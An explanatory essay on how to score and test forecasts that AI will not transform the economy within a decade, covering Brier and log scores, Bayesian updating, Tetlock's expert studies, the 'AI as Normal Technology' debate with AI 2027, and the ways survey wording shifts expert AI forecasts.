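# How to judge whether skepticism about near-term AI transformation is well calibrated

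## What calibrated skepticism means and how forecasts are scored

Skepticism about near-term AI transformation is the view that artificial intelligence will probably not, within about ten years, change the economy and society as much as electricity did. Economists, AI researchers, professional forecasters and public institutions hold versions of this view that range from mild doubt to flat dismissal. Capability skeptics expect AI to keep failing at important kinds of task. Impact skeptics accept that AI will be able to do such tasks but doubt that it will soon change growth, jobs or daily life on a large scale. A skeptic of either kind is well calibrated if events happen about as often as her stated probabilities imply, so that about one in ten of the events she gives a 10% chance occurs. Because calibration is measured across many forecasts, whether AI transforms the economy does not by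 itself show whether a skeptic was well calibrated.

Suppose two people have said "not soon" about transformative AI every year for ten years, and nothing on the scale of electricity has happened in that time. The first follows the research and keeps a written list of signs she would expect to see before a transformation. As some of them appeared, she raised her estimate of the chance of one in the coming decade from 2% to 12%. The second says "not soon" about every new technology, would have said it whatever AI labs had published, and has never given a probability. Judged only by their answers, the two have identical records of ten correct statements.

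The forecast that AI transformation is "not soon" is hard to score, partly because it fits almost any belief. Someone who sees a 40% chance of transformation by the end of 2036 can honestly say it, and so can someone who sees a 0.1% chance. Skepticism can be checked only if it means a low probability that a described event will happen by a stated date. People who expect rapid transformation should also give a probability, an event and a date, because "it's coming fast" is no easier to score.

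### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, and a forecaster can achieve it without knowing much. If one of ten events happens, a forecaster who gave each a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated, even if she knew only that such events happen about one time in ten and couldn't tell which was more likely. A second forecaster gives 50% to two of the events, including the one that happens, and 0% to the other eight. He is also perfectly calibrated, because half of his 50% events happened and none of his 0% events did. But he has also separated the likely events from the unlikely ones, an ability called discrimination.

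A skeptic who answers 5% to every question about AI may be calibrated in the same way as the first forecaster. That would be an achievement, but it would be of little use to anyone who wants to know which jobs or industries will change first.

Being right about one event is only weak evidence of good calibration. If the event doesn't happen, someone who gave it a 1% chance and someone who gave it a 40% chance were both on the right side of 50%.

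### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score is one of two formulas used for most forecast scoring. It is the average of (*f* − *x*)² over all the events, where *f* is the forecast probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and a person who always says 50% gets 0.25.

The Brier score equals the calibration error, plus a term that depends only on how common the events were, minus a credit for discrimination. In the example above, both forecasters have a calibration error of zero and a middle term of 0.09. The first gets no credit for discrimination and scores 0.09, while the second gets a credit of 0.04 and scores 0.05.

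In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) applied this split to real forecasts. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock had asked specialists and educated generalists how likely certain countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. All the outcomes were known by 2022. The two groups had almost the same calibration error, 0.002 for the proliferation experts and 0.003 for the generalists, but the experts scored higher on discrimination, 0.046 against 0.023. On a second set of questions, about secession and border changes, specialists had no advantage. The samples were very small (13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997), so the result may not generalize, but it shows that expertise can improve discrimination with little effect on calibration.

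The log score, which *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) traces to a proposal by Good in 1952, is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. If she gave an event probability *f*, her score is ln *f* if it occurred and ln(1 − *f*) if it did not. The total over a set of events is always zero or below, and closer to zero is better. (Some researchers, Tetlock among them, drop the minus sign, so that lower is better.) Both scores are "proper", meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating what she believes, without shading it toward caution or drama.

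The Brier and log scores diverge at low probabilities. Suppose exactly one of the earlier ten events with a true rate of one in ten happens. A forecaster who said 10% each time has one squared error of 0.81 and nine of 0.01, so her Brier score is 0.090. Her log score is ln 0.1 + 9 × ln 0.9, or −3.25. A forecaster who said 1% each time has a Brier score of 0.098 and a log score of −4.70. The table adds four more forecasters who also gave every event the same probability.

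| Probability given to each event | Brier score (average) | Log score (total) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.100 | minus infinity |
| 1% | 0.098 | −4.70 |
| 10% | 0.090 | −3.25 |
| 19% | 0.098 | −3.56 |
| 25% | 0.113 | −3.98 |
| 50% | 0.250 | −6.93 |

When the true probability is 10%, the Brier score penalizes a forecast of 1% only slightly, and exactly as much as a forecast of 19%, since both miss by nine points. The log score penalizes the 1% forecast clearly more. Skeptics' forecasts are in this low range, where a tenfold error is large for anyone deciding whether to prepare. The last row shows someone from the other camp, who gave even odds to ten such events and would have done worse than the overconfident skeptic on both scores.

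Jewson (2018) made this point in *The problem with the Brier score* with the 0% and 25% rows. The Brier score ranks "never" above 25%, although "never" is wrong about an event that happens one time in ten. Jewson concluded that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score. That seems too strong, and he concedes that his case rests on intuition rather than proof. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) allows that the Brier score may suit settings where overconfidence does less harm. Tetlock and colleagues favor the Brier score for routine outcomes and the log score for events with extreme tails, where society most wants forecasters not to underestimate. A transformation of the economy looks much more like an event with extreme tails.

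Under the log score, a single forecast of 0% for an event that happens makes a forecaster's overall score infinitely bad, so researchers have to adjust zeros before scoring. In the nuclear study, people could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of all answers were zero. The researchers changed each zero to 1% before taking logarithms. When skeptics' opinions are collected on such a scale, the difference between 1% and 4% is lost before scoring starts.

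The other difficulty is that luck can decide which forecaster scores better when the record is short. In the worked case, 4.61 of the 4.70 points that the 1% forecaster lost came from a single event. If none of the ten events had happened, he would have won, with −0.10 against −1.05. At a true rate of one in ten, there is about a 35% chance of that. With fifty independent events, the chance that the worse forecaster comes out ahead falls to about 3%. Even Jewson's "never" scores perfectly until the event first happens, so a perfect record of saying no may only reflect how short the record is.

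Scores also depend on the questions. The best expected Brier score is 0.25 for events with a true probability of 50% and 0.09 for events with a true probability of 10%. A skeptic who answers many questions where "no" is obvious will therefore look better than a colleague who answers hard ones, so only people who answered the same questions can be compared directly. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, scored 0.207 on its 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI. It ran a simulation to see how much chance could affect that score and found that a perfectly calibrated crowd would have scored worse nearly a quarter of the time.

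### Likelihood ratios and Bayes' rule

The log score is closely related to the ordinary way of weighing evidence. If the events are independent, as *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains, multiplying the probabilities that a forecaster gave to what happened yields the probability she gave to the whole record, and the log score is the logarithm of that product. In the worked case the 10% forecaster gave the record a probability of about 3.9% and the 1% forecaster about 0.9%. The first figure is 4.2 times the second. That number is a likelihood ratio: how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. (Ten questions about AI would rarely be independent, since one breakthrough or one recession could decide several of them, and then the ratio overstates the evidence.)

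Bayes' rule in odds form says what to do with it:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an assessor considers skeptics and enthusiasts equally likely to be right, so the starting odds are 1 to 1. The skeptics forecast a 10% chance that some event would happen within three years, and the enthusiasts forecast 50%. Tetlock and colleagues use the same two figures when they propose that rival schools of thought bet on research results in advance. If the event happens, the likelihood ratio is 50/10, so the odds move to 5 to 1 for the enthusiasts, and the assessor should now think they have about an 83% chance of being right. If it does not happen, the ratio is 90/50 in favor of the skeptics, and their chance of being right rises only to about 64%.

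People who forecast that an event is unlikely gain a little each time it doesn't happen and lose a lot when it does. A year without AI transformation is usually only weak evidence for the skeptics, because most people who expect transformation soon also expected a fair number of such years.

The same rule applies to the two people who kept saying "not soon". The habitual doubter was certain to say it every year, and the careful one was almost certain to say it as long as her estimate stayed low. The likelihood ratio of each answer is therefore close to 1, and the product of ten such ratios is still close to 1, so we can learn almost nothing from their answers about which of them is which.

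### What scoring revealed about confident experts

The practice of scoring experts like this owes much to Tetlock, who began running forecasting tournaments in the mid-1980s and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. He recruited 284 people whose work involved political or economic forecasting and collected about 28,000 predictions over nearly twenty years. According to Collins in *Expert Political judgment*, forecasters usually divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as growth below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. Tetlock then scored each person for calibration and discrimination.

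The experts did better than Berkeley undergraduates but barely better than someone who gave each outcome a one-third chance. Dan Gardner and Tetlock write in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Cato Unbound, 2011) that the average expert did slightly worse than a rule that predicted more of the same. Most of the experts were also overconfident. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that they were right about 70% of the time when they were 90% confident.

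Tetlock divided the experts into two groups whose results differed from the overall average, and he named them "hedgehogs" and "foxes" after Isaiah Berlin's terms. Hedgehogs explained everything through one big idea and were far readier to call an outcome certain or impossible. Foxes drew on many sources and often said "maybe". The hedgehogs did worse than random guessing, while the foxes beat it by a modest margin and sometimes beat the more-of-the-same rule as well. Hedgehogs forecast worse inside their own specialty than outside it, according to *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) reported that the more famous experts performed worse. According to Collins, when events surprised them, hedgehogs changed their minds by only 19% of the amount that Bayes' rule required, compared with 59% for foxes.

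AI skeptics who say "impossible" and AI enthusiasts who say "certain" make the same mistake. Optimists in Tetlock's data did no better or worse than pessimists, according to a summary of his talk at the Long Now Foundation (2007). He also told Knowledge at Wharton that people expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term. A ten-year horizon could count as either.

These findings have limits. A response on Econlib (2005) observed that Tetlock had asked about controversial questions, so he had not shown experts to be overconfident about the core findings of their fields. This is fair, but it hardly applies here, because the timing of an AI transformation is highly controversial. Tetlock and colleagues also complain that reviewers eager to expose pseudo-experts exaggerated how badly the experts had done. And some forecasters are well calibrated. Weather forecasters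 are among the best calibrated professionals studied, which Cato Unbound's essay attributes to explicit predictions and prompt, clear feedback. People who forecast the state of the economy ten years ahead get almost no such feedback.

### Testing a forecast about a single event

Tetlock could measure calibration because he had thousands of resolved questions, but an AI transformation by the end of 2036 is only one question. Suppose a skeptic gives it a 5% chance. If it doesn't happen, that is consistent with a true probability of 5%, but also with 1% or 40%. If it does happen, her forecast scores very badly, but that doesn't prove 5% was wrong, because events with a 5% chance do sometimes occur.

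In the nuclear study, a single outcome determined which group scored better. In 1997 the proliferation experts put the risk that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5%, on average, and the other participants put it at 13%. Nobody used one, so the experts scored better. Tetlock and colleagues then recalculated the scores for an imaginary history with a nuclear war between 1997 and 2007. With the same forecasts, the experts scored worse, with a log penalty of 3.21 against 2.63 for the other participants. Nobody can rerun those decades to find out whether the real risk was 5% a year or practically nothing.

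So an assessor has to come at the question indirectly. Tetlock suggested how in *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the opening chapter of his book, which Barnes & Noble carries as an excerpt. He asked two things of a good judge: that her beliefs match the observable world, and that they hang together and move when evidence arrives. For a skeptic of AI transformation, or a believer in it, that comes to seven checks, which work best in this order:

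1. Ask for an event, a threshold and a date, precise enough that a stranger could later say whether the forecast came true.
2. Count how many of the people who agree with it reached their view independently, since a hundred people who read the same essay add little to its author.
3. Find out how strongly they doubt, because a skeptic at 2% and a skeptic at 30% disagree with each other by a factor of fifteen.
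4. Compare their probability with the frequency at which earlier, similarly promising technologies transformed economies in a similar span of time.
5. Score the same people on nearer and smaller questions about AI that already have answers.
6. Look at whether their estimates moved when the evidence did, and whether they moved as far as their own earlier statements required.
7. Where the forecast comes from an institution, work out what its number assumes and measures before reading it as doubt.

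## Turning a skeptical opinion into a forecast that can be checked

"AI is overhyped" is a common skeptical opinion, but it is too vague to score. The speaker might mean that AI companies' shares are overpriced, that the systems make too many mistakes to be useful, or that businesses will gain little from them. Any one of these could be true while the others were false. If share prices fell by half in a year when AI systems improved quickly and most firms began using them, both the speaker and the people who disagreed could claim to have been right.

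An assessor has to settle five things, in this order, to turn a skeptical opinion into a forecast. Suppose an economist who has called AI overhyped agrees to answer questions.

1. The event. The assessor asks what she expects not to happen, and she says that AI won't make the economy grow much faster.
2. The threshold. She turns "much faster" into average growth in US real GDP of at least 5% a year over three years. One year wouldn't do, because an economy can grow that fast just by recovering from a recession.
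3. The date. She chooses the years 2034 to 2036, which end about ten years from now.
4. The judge, meaning the person, body or data series that will decide the matter. She names the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which publishes US GDP, and picks its first estimate for the whole of 2036, because the bureau goes on revising its figures for years.
5. The probability. She says 2%.

The probability comes last because it means little until she has fixed the other four. She can then write forecasts for the other things she might have meant. The table lists five such claims, with invented probabilities for her and for an enthusiast, who has to answer the same questions.

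| Subject | Event and threshold | Date | Judge | Skeptic | Enthusiast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | An AI system, working alone, completes at least 80 of 100 software projects that would each take an experienced programmer a month | End of 2028 | Customers who don't know whether a person or an AI did the work | 20% | 80% |
| Adoption | At least half of US firms report using AI | End of 2029 | The Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses | 25% | 70% |
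| Revenue | A company that earns most of its money from AI models has revenue of at least $300 billion in one year | Fiscal year 2030 | Its audited accounts | 15% | 60% |
| Employment | The share of Americans aged 25 to 54 with a job is at least ten percentage points lower than in 2025 | Average for 2032 | The Bureau of Labor Statistics | 2% | 20% |
| Growth | US real GDP grows by an average of at least 5% a year | 2034 to 2036 | The Bureau of Economic Analysis, first full-year estimate | 2% | 25% |

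Three of the five claims will be settled by about 2031, so both people will have a partial track record long before anyone knows whether AI has transformed the economy. Growth of 5% a year may be more than electricity ever produced, so AI could match electricity and still miss that threshold. The economist should probably give probabilities for 3% and 4% as well. A deep depression could also push employment past its threshold without any help from AI. She could add "because of AI" to the employment claim, but then someone would have to decide what caused the change, and economists would argue about that for years. It is usually better to accept a small risk that the claim comes true for some other reason.

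### Capability skepticism and impact skepticism

The capability claim could come true while the growth claim fails, and the political writer Richard Hanania thinks something like this has happened so far. He thinks people who predicted that AI would get much better very fast have clearly been right, and he points to many past forecasts that AI would never do things it later did. But he can't find the growth, job losses or radical changes to daily life that would support the separate prediction that AI would transform the world, and he asks how much longer we have to wait for them.

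The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an example of the same split in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the fast-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, published an essay about what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor write that his predictions about the technology proved "eerily accurate", while his predictions about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he has conceded.

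One essay is a small sample, though, and the lack of large effects so far counts for little against people who expected them later.

The split matters because two people can agree on the probability of transformation and disagree about nearly everything else. If transformation requires some capability, then:

P(transformation) = P(capability) × P(transformation, given the capability)

Suppose a capability skeptic and an impact skeptic both give a 5% chance to transformation by the end of 2036. The capability skeptic gives a 10% chance that AI will be able to do most office work by 2030, and a 50% chance of transformation if it can. The impact skeptic gives a 90% chance that AI will be able to do the work, but only about a 5.6% chance of transformation if it can. If AI can do most office work by 2030, the capability skeptic should raise their forecast from 5% to 50%, and the impact skeptic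 should raise theirs only to about 5.6%.

An assessor who has only the 5% figure can't tell which skeptic was wrong. So it's worth asking both skeptics and enthusiasts for the two factors separately, since an enthusiast may be very sure about capability but have hardly thought about the other factor.

### *AI as Normal Technology*

The fullest statement of impact skepticism is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and they expect AI's effects to be transformative but to take decades. Their view is skeptical about the next ten years, although they reject the label of skeptic and wrote in their guide that their view could count as skeptical only inside the Silicon Valley bubble.

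They divide the path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products from it, people start to use the products, and organizations and laws change to suit them. In slides for the World Bank with the same title as the essay, Narayanan illustrates the stages, in order, with large language models, an AI code editor, individuals making simple apps with AI, and extremely personalized software. Each stage has its own speed limit, and faster progress in the laboratory does not remove the limits on the later stages.

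Building products is slow where mistakes can do serious harm. Self-driving cars improved through a loop of driving, collecting data and driving better, much as game-playing programs improve by playing themselves. The loop took more than two decades because nobody could safely speed it up. The health-software company Epic built a tool to detect sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will keep spreading slowly in such high-stakes work, partly because regulators insist on a slow pace.

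Outside such fields, the limit is how fast people and organizations change their habits. Much of what a firm knows isn't written down, so AI products may have to learn it sector by sector or even firm by firm. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they had redesigned their buildings around it, and the gains didn't appear in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station.

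Their point about measuring adoption applies to the table. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Similarly, a survey that counts firms using AI would count a firm where one employee uses a chatbot weekly the same as a firm that had reorganized around AI. An impact skeptic would do better to forecast the share of work hours that AI assists. The 2024 figures are too old to be good evidence of how fast adoption is happening now.

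#### What the essay leaves open

Narayanan and Kapoor say that they describe the median outcome, but they give no probabilities, so readers can infer little about how likely they think transformation is in the near term. A forecaster whose median date for transformation is 2055 might put the chance of it happening by 2036 at 5% or at 30%.

They decline on the grounds that probabilities of AI risk have no foundation. They argue that with no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from, people's estimates differ by orders of magnitude. This is a fair reason not to use such numbers in cost-benefit calculations, which is the use they were discussing. But an assessor can still score a guess written down in advance, including a guess of "decades."

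They also decline to describe 2035 or 2045. When the *AI 2027* group asked them about 2027, they answered that it would look pretty much like 2025. They say they don't know what comes after the world of advanced AI that their essay sketches, and compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could not usefully have tried to predict electricity. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes their comments to allow for a gradual path over the next few decades to systems that could replace humans in much of what they do. If that reading is right, the post argues, "normal" is the wrong word. The complaint seems justified, because a position that covers both electricity and something close to artificial general intelligence (AGI) excludes very little except a fast transition. Any test of it therefore has to rely on its forecasts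 about speed.

#### What would count against it

Interest in the essay rose after August 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor told their new supporters that this disappointment was no reason to agree with them, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. They wrote that a breakthrough tomorrow would likewise be no reason to doubt them. Their position is consistent, and the impact skeptic with a 5.6% conditional probability should say the same. It also means that most AI news can't be used to test their view.

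They admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better AI systems. They are also developing their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that tests AI agents, into an early-warning system for capabilities that could transform particular fields. Once AI has those capabilities, they expect their claims about non-technical barriers to face a much harder test.

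The *AI 2027* group expects that harder test soon. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the group's organization, the AI Futures Project, predicts that a loop of self-improvement will begin within 2 to 10 years and remove the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better technical design can't overcome obstacles outside the AI system. Later in 2025, the two groups published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which makes their disagreement fairly easy to score. The *AI 2027* group expects AI to transform the world radically within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual improvement from year to year. A claim like the one about growth in the table would distinguish the two views if each side put a number on it.

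Narayanan and Kapoor's most concrete predictions in the essay are that AI won't be able to "meaningfully outperform" trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that the best AI systems had come close to top humans at forecasting. He put them at about 30 on a scale where professional superforecasters (people selected for their accuracy) score about 35, though he guessed some of the figures. He leans 70–30 toward AI eventually forecasting far better than top humans.

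The lead seems to count against the essay, but Alexander's estimate of its size leaves that open to dispute. If a prediction market stood at 50% on an event that was going to happen, he estimated, a forecaster at the limit of what AI can achieve might say somewhere between 54% and 62%. He finds even a four-point gain exciting. Narayanan and Kapoor could call it too small to be meaningful, and nobody could prove either side wrong, because "meaningfully" has no number attached. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that their predictions needed to be more precise.

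The tests used to compare forecasters are also disputed. ForecastBench, a test from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI and human forecasters partly on questions from public forecasting platforms. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that some of these, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered from standard databases and have little in common with novel geopolitical problems. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions. Its objection is still reasonable, but it would have been more persuasive if both sides had agreed on the questions before anyone saw the scores.

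### How wording moves the answer

Phrasing can greatly change the answers to a question, even one with a clear event and date. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. The survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), had two questions about machines surpassing humans at everything.

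One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast from 1,714 answers was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The other question was about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast from 774 answers was a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. Both questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

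The two answers seem to contradict each other. A surgeon's occupation consists of tasks such as examining patients, operating and explaining the risks. Machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people would do the surgeon's tasks too, so full automation should become feasible no later than high-level machine intelligence. Yet the researchers predicted that full automation would become feasible 69 years later. AI Impacts also found a gap of more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022, so a quirk of one sample can't explain it.

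Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecasts were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, but they suggest several reasons. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that no major disruption would hold back science. People who answered the question about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job that they thought machines would take over last, which may have made the difficulties more vivid. Some may have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations. Others may have thought about adoption despite being instructed not to, in which case some of the gap reflects impact skepticism, even though the question was about capability.

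AI researchers' answers imply a chance of more than 10% for every task within ten years of the survey, but less than 10% for every occupation. A writer can therefore make the researchers look bold or cautious by choosing which date to quote.

The survey also asked for answers in two forms. Half the participants gave the probability that a milestone would arrive within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group reached 50% after 34 years and the second after 17. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they gave both equal weight to arrive at the date of 2047.

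The way a question is asked can enormously change people's estimates of very unlikely events. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. The median was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing the odds of rare events such as being struck by lightning.

#### The dispute over LEAP's three scenarios

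In 2025 the same institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. An early question described three possible scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, which the institute called slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and it can resolve most customer complaints. It also makes three-minute songs as good as a major label's, and robots make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes.

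A critic argued that this was far too much progress for the slowest option, and perhaps close to AGI. He noted that forecasters on Metaculus did not expect household robots of this kind until 2032. Panelists who expected AI to stall had no scenario of their own. One of the report's authors replied that the question asked which scenario matched best, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Both points are fair, but on that reading "slow" included both people who expected almost nothing and people who expected a great deal. The share who chose it therefore doesn't show how many panelists were capability skeptics. It is even less informative about impact skeptics, because the scenarios described what AI could do and did not cover adoption. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor could have chosen "rapid" without changing their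 minds about the economy.

The other problem was that the institute first reported the answers as probabilities, saying that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. It had actually asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match.

Predicting that 25% of a panel will choose "rapid" to describe AI progress by 2030 is different from giving rapid progress a 25% chance, just as predicting that a candidate will get 55% of the vote is different from giving her a 55% chance of winning. Suppose one panelist is certain that 2030 will be ambiguous and that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid". Another thinks there is a 25% chance of changes so dramatic that everyone will choose "rapid", and a 75% chance that nobody will. Both can answer 25%, but only the second sees a 25% chance of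 rapid progress. The first sees no chance that "rapid" will win a majority.

After critics pointed this out, the institute corrected its report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The method's advantage is that the institute can score forecasts against the panel's later vote and reward accurate ones, even though nobody can measure "rapid progress" directly. But a skeptic who wants to be scored on the probability of an event has to give that probability rather than a forecast of other people's opinions.

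### How this step goes wrong

A forecast can't be checked fairly if the forecaster chooses the threshold after the event. Someone who said that AI would not pass the bar exam, and then saw OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly score among the top 10% of test takers, may reply that passing an exam isn't the same as practicing law. Narayanan and Kapoor argue convincingly that it isn't, because the exam rewards the recall of knowledge and neglects skills that are harder to test. They compare AI benchmarks to false summits, which hide a higher peak behind them. Researchers are right to set harder tests when they find such flaws. But the forecast about the exam was still wrong, and the forecaster should record that before making a new one about legal practice.

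Enthusiasts can move a threshold in the other direction. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Metaculus forecasters gave "human-machine intelligence parity" a 95% chance by 2040. The question defined parity by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. If AI passes, anyone who announces that machines now equal human intelligence will be claiming more than the forecasters predicted.

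A claim with no date can never be proved wrong. An article in Fortune (2026), which argues against panic about AI and jobs, cites an earlier prediction that truck drivers would be obsolete as soon as 2019. The article can easily dismiss that prediction because it named a year. It adds that by 2025 it was hard to find cases where language models had taken over "lots of jobs". A skeptic who expects this to continue should say how many jobs would count as "lots" and how long they expect that to hold. Otherwise, nothing that happens by 2040 could prove "AI won't replace workers" wrong.

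Conditional forecasts are harder to score. "If we get AGI, growth will explode" and "AI will pay off once firms reorganize" may both be sensible, but neither can be checked unless someone tracks whether the condition has been met. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people may not know whether they have built AGI even after the fact, in which case a forecast that depends on AGI would never resolve. Recursive self-improvement has the same problem, which is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor because they say it is the development that would make them more likely to be wrong.

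The remedy is to pick a condition that has its own threshold, date and judge. The economist could use the capability claim from the table, to which she gave a 20% chance. She might give growth of 5% a year a 6% chance if AI completes the software projects by the end of 2028, and a 1% chance if it doesn't. These numbers are consistent with her overall forecast of 2%, since 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 1% = 2%. At the end of 2028, she drops the forecast whose condition wasn't met, without scoring it, and keeps the other.

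## Why the existence of skeptics proves little and what their share can show

Journalists and officials often point out that some experts still doubt that AI will soon transform the economy. This is true, but it would almost certainly be true whether the doubters were right or wrong. Suppose a field has *N* experts and each has a probability *p* of being skeptical, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them is skeptical is

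1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

An assessor might believe that 1% of experts would be skeptical if transformation were near and 50% if it were not. Among 1,000 experts, the chance of finding at least one skeptic would then be 99.996% if transformation is near and practically 100% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is about 1.00004, so by Bayes' rule, learning that at least one skeptic exists should barely change the assessor's odds.

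Experts influence each other, which makes unanimity a little more likely than the formula implies, but AI experts have never come close to it. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll taken at a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% thought machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and 5% expected it within ten years. AI has changed enormously since then, but it is still easy to find experts who hold each of these views.

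The same calculation applies to the statement enthusiasts often quote, that "some experts are convinced that transformation is near". It also applies to forecasts. Someone who predicts that there will still be AI skeptics in 2036 will almost certainly be right but deserves almost no credit, because even if the economy were growing at 10% a year by then, a few economists would still argue that something other than AI had caused it.

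### Testing the share of experts who are skeptical

The share of experts who are skeptical can be better evidence, but only if an assessor knows what share to expect if transformation is near and what share if it isn't. Suppose those shares are 20% and 60%, and a survey finds that 40 of 100 experts are skeptical.

If the experts formed their opinions independently, each skeptic is three times as probable if transformation is not near (60% against 20%). Each of the other 60 experts is half as probable (40% against 80%). The likelihood ratio is therefore

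3⁴⁰ × 0.5⁶⁰ ≈ 10.5

This favors "not near" by 10.5 to 1, but if two of the skeptics changed their minds, leaving 38, the same calculation would favor "near" by 3.4 to 1. Two people in a hundred changing their minds is too little reason to reverse a view of the economy's future, so the 10.5 to 1 ratio is weaker evidence than it looks.

The trouble is the assumption of independence. AI experts read the same papers, attend the same conferences and react to the same product launches. Statisticians allow for this with the effective sample size, the number of independent opinions that would carry as much information as the larger number of correlated ones:

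effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here *n* is the number of experts and *r* is the average correlation between two experts' answers. With 100 experts and a correlation of 0.2, the effective sample size is 100/20.8, or about 4.8. The assessor corrects the likelihood ratio by raising it to the power 4.8/100, so 10.5 to 1 becomes about 1.1 to 1. This correction is approximate. A fuller model (the beta-binomial distribution), which allows opinion across the whole field to shift together, gives about 1.3 to 1, which is hardly more useful.

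The table repeats the calculation for other results and correlations, with the same expected shares of 20% and 60%.

| Skeptics among 100 experts | Independent | Correlation 0.05 | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 350 trillion to 1 for "near" | 280 to 1 for "near" | 5 to 1 for "near" | 1.9 to 1 for "near" |
| 40 | 10.5 to 1 for "not near" | 1.5 to 1 for "not near" | 1.1 to 1 for "not near" | 1.05 to 1 for "not near" |
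| 60 | 39 quadrillion to 1 for "not near" | 610 to 1 for "not near" | 6 to 1 for "not near" | 2.1 to 1 for "not near" |

The trillions and quadrillions are absurd, and they come entirely from assuming that the experts' opinions are independent. If the opinions have a correlation of 0.2, a lopsided survey still provides some evidence, but about as much as a handful of independent opinions would. Asking more people barely helps, because a thousand experts would have an effective sample size of 4.98, and no number of experts would push it above 5.

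#### Where the expected shares come from

The 20%, the 60% and the correlation of 0.2 are assumptions, and the answer depends heavily on them. If the expected shares were 35% and 45%, finding 40 skeptics would not be evidence for either side, even if all 100 experts were independent. Anyone who cites a survey as evidence about transformation assumes some pair of expected shares, usually without stating it.

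An assessor can base the shares on smaller questions that now have answers. Surveys of AI researchers have asked about dozens of narrower milestones. For those that arrived, the assessor can work out what share of researchers had doubted them a few years earlier, and do the same for those that did not arrive on time. The two averages would be far better than guesses, although experts may be worse at foreseeing a transformed economy than a program that wins at a particular game. The assessor can also ask skeptics and enthusiasts, before a survey, what result they would expect if they were right. If both expect 40%, the survey can't help show which side is right.

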